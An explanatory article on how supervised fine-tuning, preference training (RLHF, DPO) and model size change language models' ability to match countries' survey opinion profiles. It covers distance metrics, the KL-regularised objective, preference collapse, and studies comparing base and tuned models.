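# How preference fine-tuning and model size change a language model's ability to match national opinion

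## National opinion profiles, cues and what "steerable" means

Survey organisations ask people in dozens of countries the same questions about politics, religion, work and family, and publish each country's answers. Researchers now put those questions to language models too, often with an instruction to answer as people from a named country would, and compare the models' answers with the published ones. The results help researchers judge whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. They are also relevant to the concern, raised by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, that a model that over-represents some opinions could promote one dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike.

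A model's ability to do this could depend on its size and on the training it received after it learned to predict text.

### From base model to tuned model

A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. When given a prompt, a base model continues it as if it were part of a document. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model produces the name George W. Bush, followed by loosely related web text about governors, calendar years and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, completes the same words with two sentences that give the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. In survey work, a base model therefore needs a prompt that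 a survey answer would naturally continue, while a model with further training will usually follow an instruction.

The first training stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. Lambert says this stage mostly teaches format and basic instruction-following.

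Preference fine-tuning comes next, and it works on whole responses. Instead of showing the model one response to copy, developers show it which of two responses is better. The older way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their procedure is still a good guide to the method:

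1. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers used these for SFT, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeller would prefer.
3. On about 31,000 further prompts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model (the usual form of RLHF also penalises drift away from the SFT model).

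Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to broader human values. The prompts were mostly in English. This is an obvious way for one group's outlook to enter the model, though it does not prove that the labellers' opinions did.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the same kind of preference pairs, without the separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model, normally the SFT version. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF with a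 simpler method, so it makes sense to treat the two as variants of one stage.

Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on checking the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Opinion questions, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, can't be checked this way, so this stage probably gives no direct signal about opinions, though it might shift them as a side effect.

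A tuned model is one that has gone through SFT and usually preference fine-tuning as well, but the training stages and their order vary. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage. It also lists a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. The developers of these models released checkpoints (saved copies) after the separate stages, which are valuable because comparing only the base model with the finished version cannot show which stage caused a change.

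### What a national opinion profile is

A national opinion profile is the set of percentages of a country's respondents who chose each answer option, across many survey questions. One convenient source is GlobalOpinionQA, compiled by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), each entry gives the question, its answer options, the source survey and, for each country, the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

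The calculation is just a share. For country c, question q and option o:

P_c(o | q) = (respondents from c who chose o on q) / (respondents from c who answered q)

In one question, people choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The share of answers favoring the economy was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. Each country's shares for all the options on this question form one row of its national profile.

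The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has since covered more than 120 societies. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the seventh wave. The target population is everyone aged 18 or over living in a private household in the country, whatever their citizenship or language. Most interviews took place face to face, but Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, the United States and some other countries relied partly or wholly on online or other remote methods. Under the survey's rules, the effective sample should be 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones and at least 1,500 in very large or diverse ones.

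Samples of that size leave some noise in the target. If 60% of 1,200 respondents say yes, the 95% margin of error under simple random sampling is just under three percentage points either way, so a model that misses the published figure by two points may still match national opinion.

The survey data used as targets also go out of date. The seventh wave's final update, in April 2024, added data for India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. That was too late for GlobalOpinionQA, which dates from 2023. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Researchers who score a current model against the seventh wave are comparing it with opinions from about 2017 to 2022. Where opinion has changed since then, a model can score lower because it reflects current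 views.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country hides variation among its people. The profile keeps the split on each question but doesn't show which opinions the same people hold together, such as whether the Turks who prefer a strong economy also think men make better business executives. Anthropic also warns that these surveys were not designed to evaluate language models, so it is uncertain how well they measure what researchers intend when a model answers them.

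### Three kinds of cue

A cue is anything researchers add or change to point the model at a population. Without a cue, the prompt contains only the question and its options. Durmus and colleagues end this prompt where the model must give an option letter, and they treat the probabilities it assigns to the letters as its answer distribution. Other studies sample many replies, or have the model write out percentages, a format called a verbalised distribution.

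The country prompt is the simplest cue. GlobalOpinionQA's version puts the words "How would someone from [country] answer the following question" before the question. This wording is ambiguous because "someone from Russia" is one person. A model scored on guessing that person's answer should always name the most common one, but a model whose probabilities reflect uncertainty about who the person is should match the distribution of answers in the Russian population. Other prompts refer to the population directly, which avoids some of this ambiguity.

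A language cue asks the question in a country's language without naming the country. Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. This is a much weaker hint than a country prompt. Turkish points mainly to one country, but Spanish points to Spain and most of Latin America, and English to places as different as Nigeria and New Zealand. A country can also have several languages. The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak, so a single national profile may pool answers given in different languages. A model that gives the same answer in Turkish as in English is not failing to follow instructions, because the prompt didn't tell it to answer as a Turk.

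In-context examples are sample answers from the target person or population, placed in the prompt before the new question. A prompt might list ten answers that one respondent in Jakarta gave and then ask for the eleventh. A country prompt relies on what the model already associates with Indonesia, whereas examples provide evidence about the target from which the model can infer the new answer. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) use a similar method with personality traits and political leanings in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They place k statements typical of a trait in the model's instructions, as principles to abide by, and vary k to see how much prompting it takes to change the model's answers.

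### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People call a model "steerable" when it can take on a specified outlook on request. Studies use the word for different measurements, so it helps to separate four quantities.

A model's default answers are the ones it gives when the prompt specifies no population. One can compare them with any country's profile, but a close match means only that the model starts near that profile.

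Responsiveness is how far the answers move when the cue changes, whether or not they move to the right place. The steerability index of Miehling and colleagues belongs here. It uses the Wasserstein distance W, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For steering in the positive direction of a trait, with k statements in the prompt, the index is

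γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺max) − W(p⁺ₖ, p⁺max)] / W(p⁺max, p⁻max)

Here p is the model's profile without steering, p⁺ₖ is its profile with the k statements, and p⁺max and p⁻max are the profiles it would have if all its answers went in the positive or negative direction. The index is 0 if the statements change nothing and negative if they move the model opposite to the intended direction. It measures movement toward an extreme and doesn't use the opinions of any real group of people.

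Fidelity is how close the answers under a cue come to the target population's real distribution. This is what Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, mean by steerability, in a study of demographic groups within the United States. For each question they try three prompts: one gives the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, one puts it in a short self-description, and one tells the model to pretend to be a member. They score each result as

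1 − W(model's answers, group's answers) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, keep the best of the three scores, and average over the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Keeping the best prompt for each question makes the measure somewhat generous. It also contains no term for movement, so a model that already sits close to a group can score well without responding to the prompt at all.

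Within-country spread is how much of the disagreement among a country's people the model's answers reproduce. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. For a yes/no question with a share p of yes answers, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 when all answers are the same.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Responsiveness and fidelity both need a measure of distance between answer distributions. The simplest is total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute differences:

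TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between P and Q runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. On a yes/no question it is the gap between the two yes shares, and in general it is the fraction of answers that would have to change to turn P into Q.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

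An option with probability zero adds nothing to the sum in the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). With base-2 logarithms, JSD ranges from 0 to 1, and swapping P and Q doesn't change it. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is easy to confuse with the divergence. Durmus and colleagues report similarity as 1 minus the distance, not the divergence.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance. They give the example of a question that every human answers with "A great deal". By TVD, a model that always answers "A fair amount" is as wrong as one that always answers "Not at all", although the first is plainly closer.

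### A worked example

In a made-up example, 60% of people in country A and 35% in country B answer yes to a yes/no question, and the rest answer no. Researchers prompt a base model and a tuned model for each country in turn.

| | Yes/no for A | Yes/no for B | TVD between A and B | Mean TVD to the real countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60/40 | 35/65 | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 57/43 | 50/50 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
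| Tuned model | 98/2 | 3/97 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The tuned model responds more strongly to the country name than the base model does, but it matches national opinion less closely. Its answers move by 0.95 when the country name changes, while the base model's move by 0.07 and the real difference between the countries is 0.25. The base model misses country A by 0.03 and country B by 0.15, an average of 0.09. The tuned model misses them by 0.38 and 0.32, an average of 0.35.

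The tuned model has also lost nearly all the disagreement. Two people from country A differ on this question 48% of the time. Two answers from the base model, prompted for A, differ 49% of the time, and two from the tuned model differ about 4% of the time.

The tuned model does, however, put the majority on the correct side in both countries, while the base model shows a tie in country B. A study that scored only the most common answer would rank the tuned model first.

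Low error doesn't prove skill either, because a model can achieve it without responding to the country name. Suppose a third model ignored the name and answered 47.5% yes for every country. Its mean TVD would be 0.125, far lower than the tuned model's.

The size of the gap between the tuned and base models also depends on the measure. By TVD, the tuned model's error is about four times the base model's. By JSD, the mean errors are roughly 0.009 for the base model and 0.16 for the tuned model, a ratio of nearly 19, because JSD shrinks small differences much more than large ones. Figures from studies that use different measures cannot be compared without conversion.

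### The two questions

The first question is what fine-tuning does to these four quantities. The claim that preference training makes models "less steerable" could mean that naming a country hardly changes a tuned model's answers, or that it changes them a lot but turns them into a caricature of that country's opinions. Fixing one of these faults could make the other worse.

The second question is what effect size has, where size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, trained InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A larger model may have learned more about what people in Russia or Turkey think, which should improve fidelity. Or it may just change its answers more when told to sound Russian, which would increase responsiveness without improving fidelity. The effect of size may also differ before and after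 fine-tuning, since a model can have accurate information about a country's opinions and still have learned to answer each question with a single confident choice.

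## Theory: why training on pooled preferences could flatten national differences

RLHF and DPO optimize the same objective, which has an exact solution. We can therefore derive how preference fine-tuning should change a model's answers under a country prompt, then check whether real models behave that way.

### The objective and its solution

Let x be a prompt and y a possible response, which for a survey question can be a single option letter. A policy π gives each response a probability π(y|x). The starting policy π₀ is the model as it stands before preference fine-tuning, normally the SFT version. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y. Training looks for the policy that maximises

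E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

This penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that are rare under π₀. The positive number β sets the balance between the two terms, with a larger β weakening the pull toward the starting model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses this form of the objective. Many other papers multiply the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so their β is the reciprocal of this one. Values from those papers have been converted below.

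The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra shows why. For any policy π, the objective equals (1/β) · [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

With two options X and Y, Z(x) cancels out of the odds:

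log[π*(X) / π*(Y)] = log[π₀(X) / π₀(Y)] + β · [r(X) − r(Y)]

So training adds β times the reward gap to the log-odds that the model started with.

### What happens to a country prompt

Suppose the starting model gives option X a probability of 55% with no cue and 20% when the prompt names country C. Suppose also that X has the same reward advantage over Y in both cases, and that β times this advantage equals 3. Training then multiplies the odds of X by e³, or about 20, whatever the prompt. Without a cue, X rises from 55% to about 96%. With the cue, it rises from 20% to about 83%.

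The country name still shifts the log-odds by 1.59, as much as before. Its effect on the probability has shrunk from 35 percentage points to about 13, because both probabilities are now near the top of the scale, where a given change in log-odds changes the probability less. A researcher would therefore report that responsiveness had fallen by almost two thirds if they measured it by TVD, but that it had not changed if they measured it in log-odds.

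Fidelity declines more. If country C's true share was 20%, the tuned model is off by 0.63 in total variation distance (TVD) and puts the majority on the wrong side.

An equal reward gap doesn't always flatten the differences, though. The table adds a country D, for which the starting model gives X only 2%.

| β × reward gap | X with no cue | X for country C | X for country D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 55% | 20% | 2% |
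| 1 | 77% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 96% | 83% | 29% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 89% |

When β times the gap is 1, the effect of naming country C is slightly larger than before training, and the effect of naming country D has grown from 53 points to 72. All three answers come together only at larger values. The model's majority answer for a country switches to X once β times the gap exceeds the log of the starting odds against X, which is 1.39 for country C and 3.89 for country D. Under this kind of training, the model's answers stay distinct longest for the countries whose opinions are furthest from the rewarded option.

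The opposite case is a reward that depends on following the cue. Suppose annotators know that most people in country C choose Y, and prefer the response that says so. With no cue, the reward gap is zero and X stays at 55%. With the cue, β times the gap is −3, and X falls from 20% to about 1%. The effect of the country name grows from 35 points to 54. Tuning has made the model more responsive to the country but its answers less accurate, because the 20% of the population who choose X are now represented in only about 1% of answers. Two random answers for country C differed 32% of the time before training and about 2% afterwards. With the reward that ignored the country name, that figure fell only to 28%.

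Whether training flattens national differences therefore depends on how the reward gap changes with the cue. I know of no general reason for the gap to stay the same or to follow the country's opinion, and a reward model can fall anywhere between the two.

Ordinary preference data mostly contain requests for help, so the reward for answering "as someone from Turkey" probably depends on how the reward model generalises from other prompts.

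### How a pool of annotators produces the reward gap

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being the preferred response:

P(annotators prefer X to Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

If a share s of the annotators prefers X and the reward model fits this exactly, the reward gap is log[s / (1 − s)]. Substituting this gap into the solution shows that training multiplies the starting odds of X by [s / (1 − s)]^β. When β is 10, the product of 3 in the example above requires a majority of only 57%. A pool could reach that figure if 90% of its annotators came from a country where 62% prefer X and the other 10% came from country C, where 20% do.

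Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use an even narrower majority in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of labellers prefer one response, an accurate reward model scores it slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty gives that response every time. With the penalty, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either response ends up giving the preferred one about 60% of the time when β is 10 and about 98% when β is 100.

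Because DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, pooling affects it too. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) point out that both methods often assume all annotators have the same preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when that assumption is false. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's identity is one example, because developers combine the comparisons anonymously. In their illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention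 the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

Their main theorem says which responses come out ahead. The learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b P(annotators prefer a to b)

Here A is the set of possible responses, |A| is its size, and a tie counts as one half. With two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. With more options, it can be a compromise, so pooling doesn't always favour the largest group. If 55% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X, the Borda counts are 0.53 for X, 0.65 for Y and 0.32 for Z. Preference fine-tuning would then push the model toward Y, although a majority prefers X.

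The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly sampled pairs, and a reward function that can take any value for any response. It covers only the order of the rewards; how strongly the final model favors the highest-reward response depends on the gaps between rewards and on β. In a talk on the same work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers notes that the learned order sometimes matches the order of the underlying utilities and sometimes reverses it.

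Naming a country in the prompt reveals part of the hidden context, which complicates applying the theorem to national opinion. A reward model trained on enough comparisons that name countries could learn a different reward for each country. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect a single pooled outlook in a model's default answers than in its answers to prompts that name a country.

### Preference collapse

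Xiao and colleagues show that, even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model generally doesn't reproduce the split in the pooled preferences. Pooling would matter less if it did. When β is 1, the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by the share of annotators who prefer it. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X. If the starting model gives X a probability of 80%, the tuned model gives it 86%. If the starting model gives X only 20%, the tuned model gives it 27%, so the response most annotators prefer remains the less likely one. The result matches the annotators only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split.

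Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". If the starting model gives a response almost no probability, the tuned model will too, however many annotators like it. They looked for the conditions that produce it in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The starting models' relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be part of the reason, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every additional token. That explanation wouldn't apply to single-letter survey answers, so collapse could be less common there.

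The proof by Xiao and colleagues assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. They judge success by how well the model matches the annotators, whereas a country prompt asks for the opinions of people who may not be among the annotators. The starting model's influence, which they treat as a bias, may be the only source of information about country C. If a model matched the pool perfectly and the reward ignored the country name, it would give the pool's 57% for every country. In this case, the penalty that pulls the model toward its starting point protects national differences.

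### Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences

Another common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. As shown above, preference fine-tuning minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), from the model π to the target π*. The "forward" version, KL(π* ‖ π), swaps the two.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the usual contrast between reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, and forward KL, which is mass-covering. Reverse KL heavily penalises a model for giving answers that are rare in the target, but only lightly for leaving out common ones, so the model can settle on one peak. Forward KL heavily penalises the model for leaving out any answer that the target contains, but lets it put some probability on answers that are unlikely in the target.

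Suppose 49.5% of the target distribution supports a policy, 49.5% opposes it and 1% is undecided, and a model can produce only two distributions. One puts 98% on support and 1% on each of the other options. The other gives each option a third. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for the one-sided distribution and 0.91 for the even one, so minimizing it selects the one-sided distribution. The forward divergence is 1.59 for the one-sided distribution and 0.36 for the even one, so minimizing it selects the even distribution.

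Reverse KL is more practical for developers because it requires only samples from the model being trained, while forward KL to the target is intractable, according to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026).

The example works only because the model cannot produce the target. If it could, minimizing either divergence would select the target, since both would be zero there. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the usual account in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that a language model is flexible enough that the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence, and that with common settings the target already has a single peak. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, at a β of 1,000 the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When the rewards are equal,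 training leaves the ratio between the responses unchanged, so a response that started out rare stays rare.

A β of 1,000 is at the weak end of the penalties in use. Xiao and colleagues used values equivalent to 1, 2 and 10 in their experiments. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that developers now tend to use a small fixed penalty, and that many recipes for reasoning models have none. Those recipes mostly reward checkable answers, so they provide little evidence of how strongly current training affects a model's opinions.

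Other work divides along similar lines. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL, specifically under misspecification, where the model cannot fit its target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, since every response that the starting model could give keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. In the last row of the table above, option Y still has 0.2% with no cue, which a survey researcher would not consider enough to preserve the minority opinion.

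GX-Chen and colleagues' account is more useful for national opinion, because a model can in principle give any split over four option letters. It also implies that reversing the penalty is not an easy fix, since they show that a forward-KL penalty leads to a different target that can be just as concentrated. Objectives that specify the desired distribution directly are a separate approach. The term "mode-seeking" has nevertheless spread to survey work. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use it in *SIMBENCH* to explain why instruction tuning helps models on questions where people agree and hurts them where people are divided.

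### From the ideal solution to a trained model

Real training stops before it reaches the optimum. A short run leaves the model somewhere between its starting answers and π*, so the flattening can be milder than the formula implies. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but it can't remove the bias, because training still moves the model toward π*.

Reward models are also imperfect. Annotators usually compare whole responses, and they may prefer one because it is clear or polite, regardless of the opinion in it. The reward gap between two option letters could then be close to zero or reflect an accident of the training data. Neither the Borda theorem nor the preference-collapse result predicts which opinions such errors would favour.

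SFT needs a separate analysis because it has no reward and, in its standard form, no penalty for moving away from the base model. Training on example responses amounts to minimising forward KL from the data to the model. If the examples contained a country's answers in their true proportions, a flexible model would learn those proportions. But Dierking and colleagues note that if the examples contain one fixed answer to each question, the best solution gives that answer a probability of 1. SFT can therefore remove disagreement even though forward KL is mass-covering.

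The formula also treats each prompt separately, so training on one question does not change the answers to others. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on questions that name no country could weaken its use of country names. The cue's effect on the log-odds would then shrink, whereas the formula holds it constant when the reward gap is equal. To separate these possibilities, Dierking and colleagues distinguish "default collapse", in which a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, from "steerability loss", in which explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. A model can have either without the other, and the paper measures both in training runs at different values of β.

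## Released models before and after fine-tuning: default answers

When developers release both a base model and its tuned version, researchers can ask both the same survey questions without naming a country and measure how much the default answers changed. The developers changed many things at once between versions, so this comparison can show that the answers changed, and sometimes at which stage, but not which part of the training caused the change.

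*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) made the first comparison of this kind across both countries and training stages. Durmus and colleagues had tested a single finished model, and Santurkar and colleagues had compared base and tuned models only with groups inside the United States.

### Nine models and seven countries

The nine models have about 7 billion parameters each. They are two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.1, four finished chat models built from them, and the three SFT versions that were public.

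| Finished model | Base model | SFT version | Preference stage | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | not released | RLHF | people |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Starling LM | Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | reinforcement learning with a reward model | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr Beta | Mistral | Mistral SFT | DPO | GPT-4 |

From each of seven world regions, Ryan and colleagues took the country with the most data in GlobalOpinionQA: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. Only 245 questions had answers from all seven. The prompt named no country, and they read each model's answer distribution from the probabilities of the option letters. They describe their similarity score as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whereas Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, so comparing the size of scores across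 the two studies would be unwise.

For each of the other six countries they then calculated what can be called the US lead, the model's similarity to the United States minus its similarity to that country. These are the figures for Llama 2, in percentage points:

| US lead over | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

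The other chat models showed similar trends. Both base models gave answers closer to Nigeria's profile than to the US profile, and tuning reversed this order in every case. Tuning did not significantly change how much closer the answers were to the US profile than to Germany's or Australia's.

Responses to a question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable help to explain that last result. In the United States, 33% of people call it acceptable, 16% unacceptable and 47% not a moral issue. The figures are similar in Australia (36%, 10% and 46%) and Germany (41%, 14% and 40%), but 86% of people in Jordan and 69% in Nigeria call it unacceptable. A model whose answers approach the American profile on a question like this will almost inevitably approach the Australian and German ones too. The finding is therefore better described as a shift toward a group of Western countries, relative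 to Jordan, China and Nigeria, than as a shift toward America in particular.

The US lead can grow even while a model's answers become less like American ones. For example, if a base model gives each of the four options on the alcohol question 25% (the fourth option is that it depends on the situation), its similarity, measured as 1 minus the JSD, is about 0.90 to the United States and 0.70 to Jordan. If the tuned model always answers "not a moral issue", its similarity falls to 0.66 for the United States and 0.26 for Jordan. The US lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although the tuned model matches both countries worse than the base model did. Ryan and colleagues state their result in relative terms, so it is compatible with a model that has moved toward Western opinion and also with one that has become much more certain of an answer that is more common in the West.

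### Which stage moved the answers

Llama 2 is the only chat model here whose SFT version is not public, so nobody outside Meta can separate the effects of SFT and preference fine-tuning in its figures.

In a supplementary test, Ryan and colleagues repeated the survey on two pairs of models from Chinese companies: Qwen1.5-7B and its chat version from Alibaba, and Yi-6B and its chat version from 01.AI. Alibaba had used RLHF, while 01.AI had stopped after SFT. Yi's similarity to Jordan, China and Nigeria fell relative to its similarity to the United States, while Qwen's changed less. SFT alone can apparently produce the effect, since Yi had no preference stage, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

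The Yi result also counts against explaining the shift simply by who trains the model. A Chinese company tuned Yi on data that included a collection of almost entirely Chinese text, and its default answers still moved away from the Chinese profile relative to the American one.

Another experiment in the same paper also suggests that SFT has the larger effect, though it measures skill rather than opinion. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, then tried to name the word. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The preference stage that followed changed accuracy much less.

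The theory of pooled preferences is somewhat harder to apply to these cases. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's judgements, so their preference data did not come directly from a pool of human annotators. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own training, but then any group of people would have influenced the final answers only through several steps.

### The Starling reward model and its rankings of countries

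Unusually, the developers of Starling LM also released the reward model they had trained it with, so Ryan and colleagues could look for an outlook in the reward model and then check whether the language model had acquired it.

They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit whose answer is a country, such as which country has the best flag or the worst cuisine. They turned each question into a sentence with a blank, filled the blank with each of 181 countries, and recorded the reward for each version. They then ranked the countries by reward for each question, reversed the ranking if the question was negative, and averaged the rankings across all questions.

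The result closely tracked Gallup polls in which about 1,000 American adults rated foreign countries, with a rank correlation of 0.926 for the 2017 poll and 0.849 for the 2023 poll. Among the countries Gallup asked about, the United Kingdom and Canada ranked highest, and Afghanistan and North Korea ranked lowest.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the reward model had learned American preferences, because it covers only about 20 countries, including several that people in most places would probably rate poorly. The full ranking is unlikely to match the preferences of Americans, or of anyone else. Morocco comes first, the United States second, Botswana fifth and Canada 49th, and Jordan is two places above Germany.

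The researchers ranked the countries again with each of the nine language models, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The rankings were very similar among the Llama models and among the Mistral models. The reward model's ranking correlated poorly with all nine, including Starling LM's. Training Starling LM against the reward model had left its ranking of countries close to its base model's.

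Ryan and colleagues infer that preference training does not affect a model's answers on topics missing from the training prompts. This fits the formula for the ideal solution, which treats each prompt separately. A reward model can rate Morocco very high or very low, but those ratings don't affect training if none of the prompts concerns countries.

Another explanation is that the test missed a modest change in what the model would say when asked. The perplexity of "The best coffee comes from Ethiopia" depends heavily on how often those words occurred together in the original training text, which could easily hide such a change. The test also covers only one reward model, and it concerns opinions about countries, not the opinions of their people.

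Still, the Starling case is a reason to test whether a reward model's lean transfers to the language model tuned with it before assuming that it does. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some social groups over others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between their orderings of groups on American survey questions. This shared lean is a plausible source of a shared lean in tuned models.

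### Base and tuned models on American partisan scales

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B with respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. They asked each version about policies such as gun control and health care, five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. They then used each version's most common answer to each question to place it on a left–right scale calculated from the voters' answers.

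In the 2022 survey, people who identify as strong Democrats average −3.06 on this scale, and strong Republicans about +4.2. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the centre, while Llama's scored −1.73. The tuned versions all scored around −2.75, a shift to the left of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. On the 2024 questions, Qwen shifted 3.0 points to the left, Falcon 2.4 and Llama 1.6.

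The study's standard prompt tells the model to pretend to be a US voter, so these are not quite default answers. The instruction seems to matter little, since answers with and without it agreed at about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa across 33 models, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But it makes the tuned models' result look worse, because they were asked to answer as an American voter and gave answers close to a strong Democrat's. A shift toward "US opinion" on international questions can therefore go together with a shift away from the average American.

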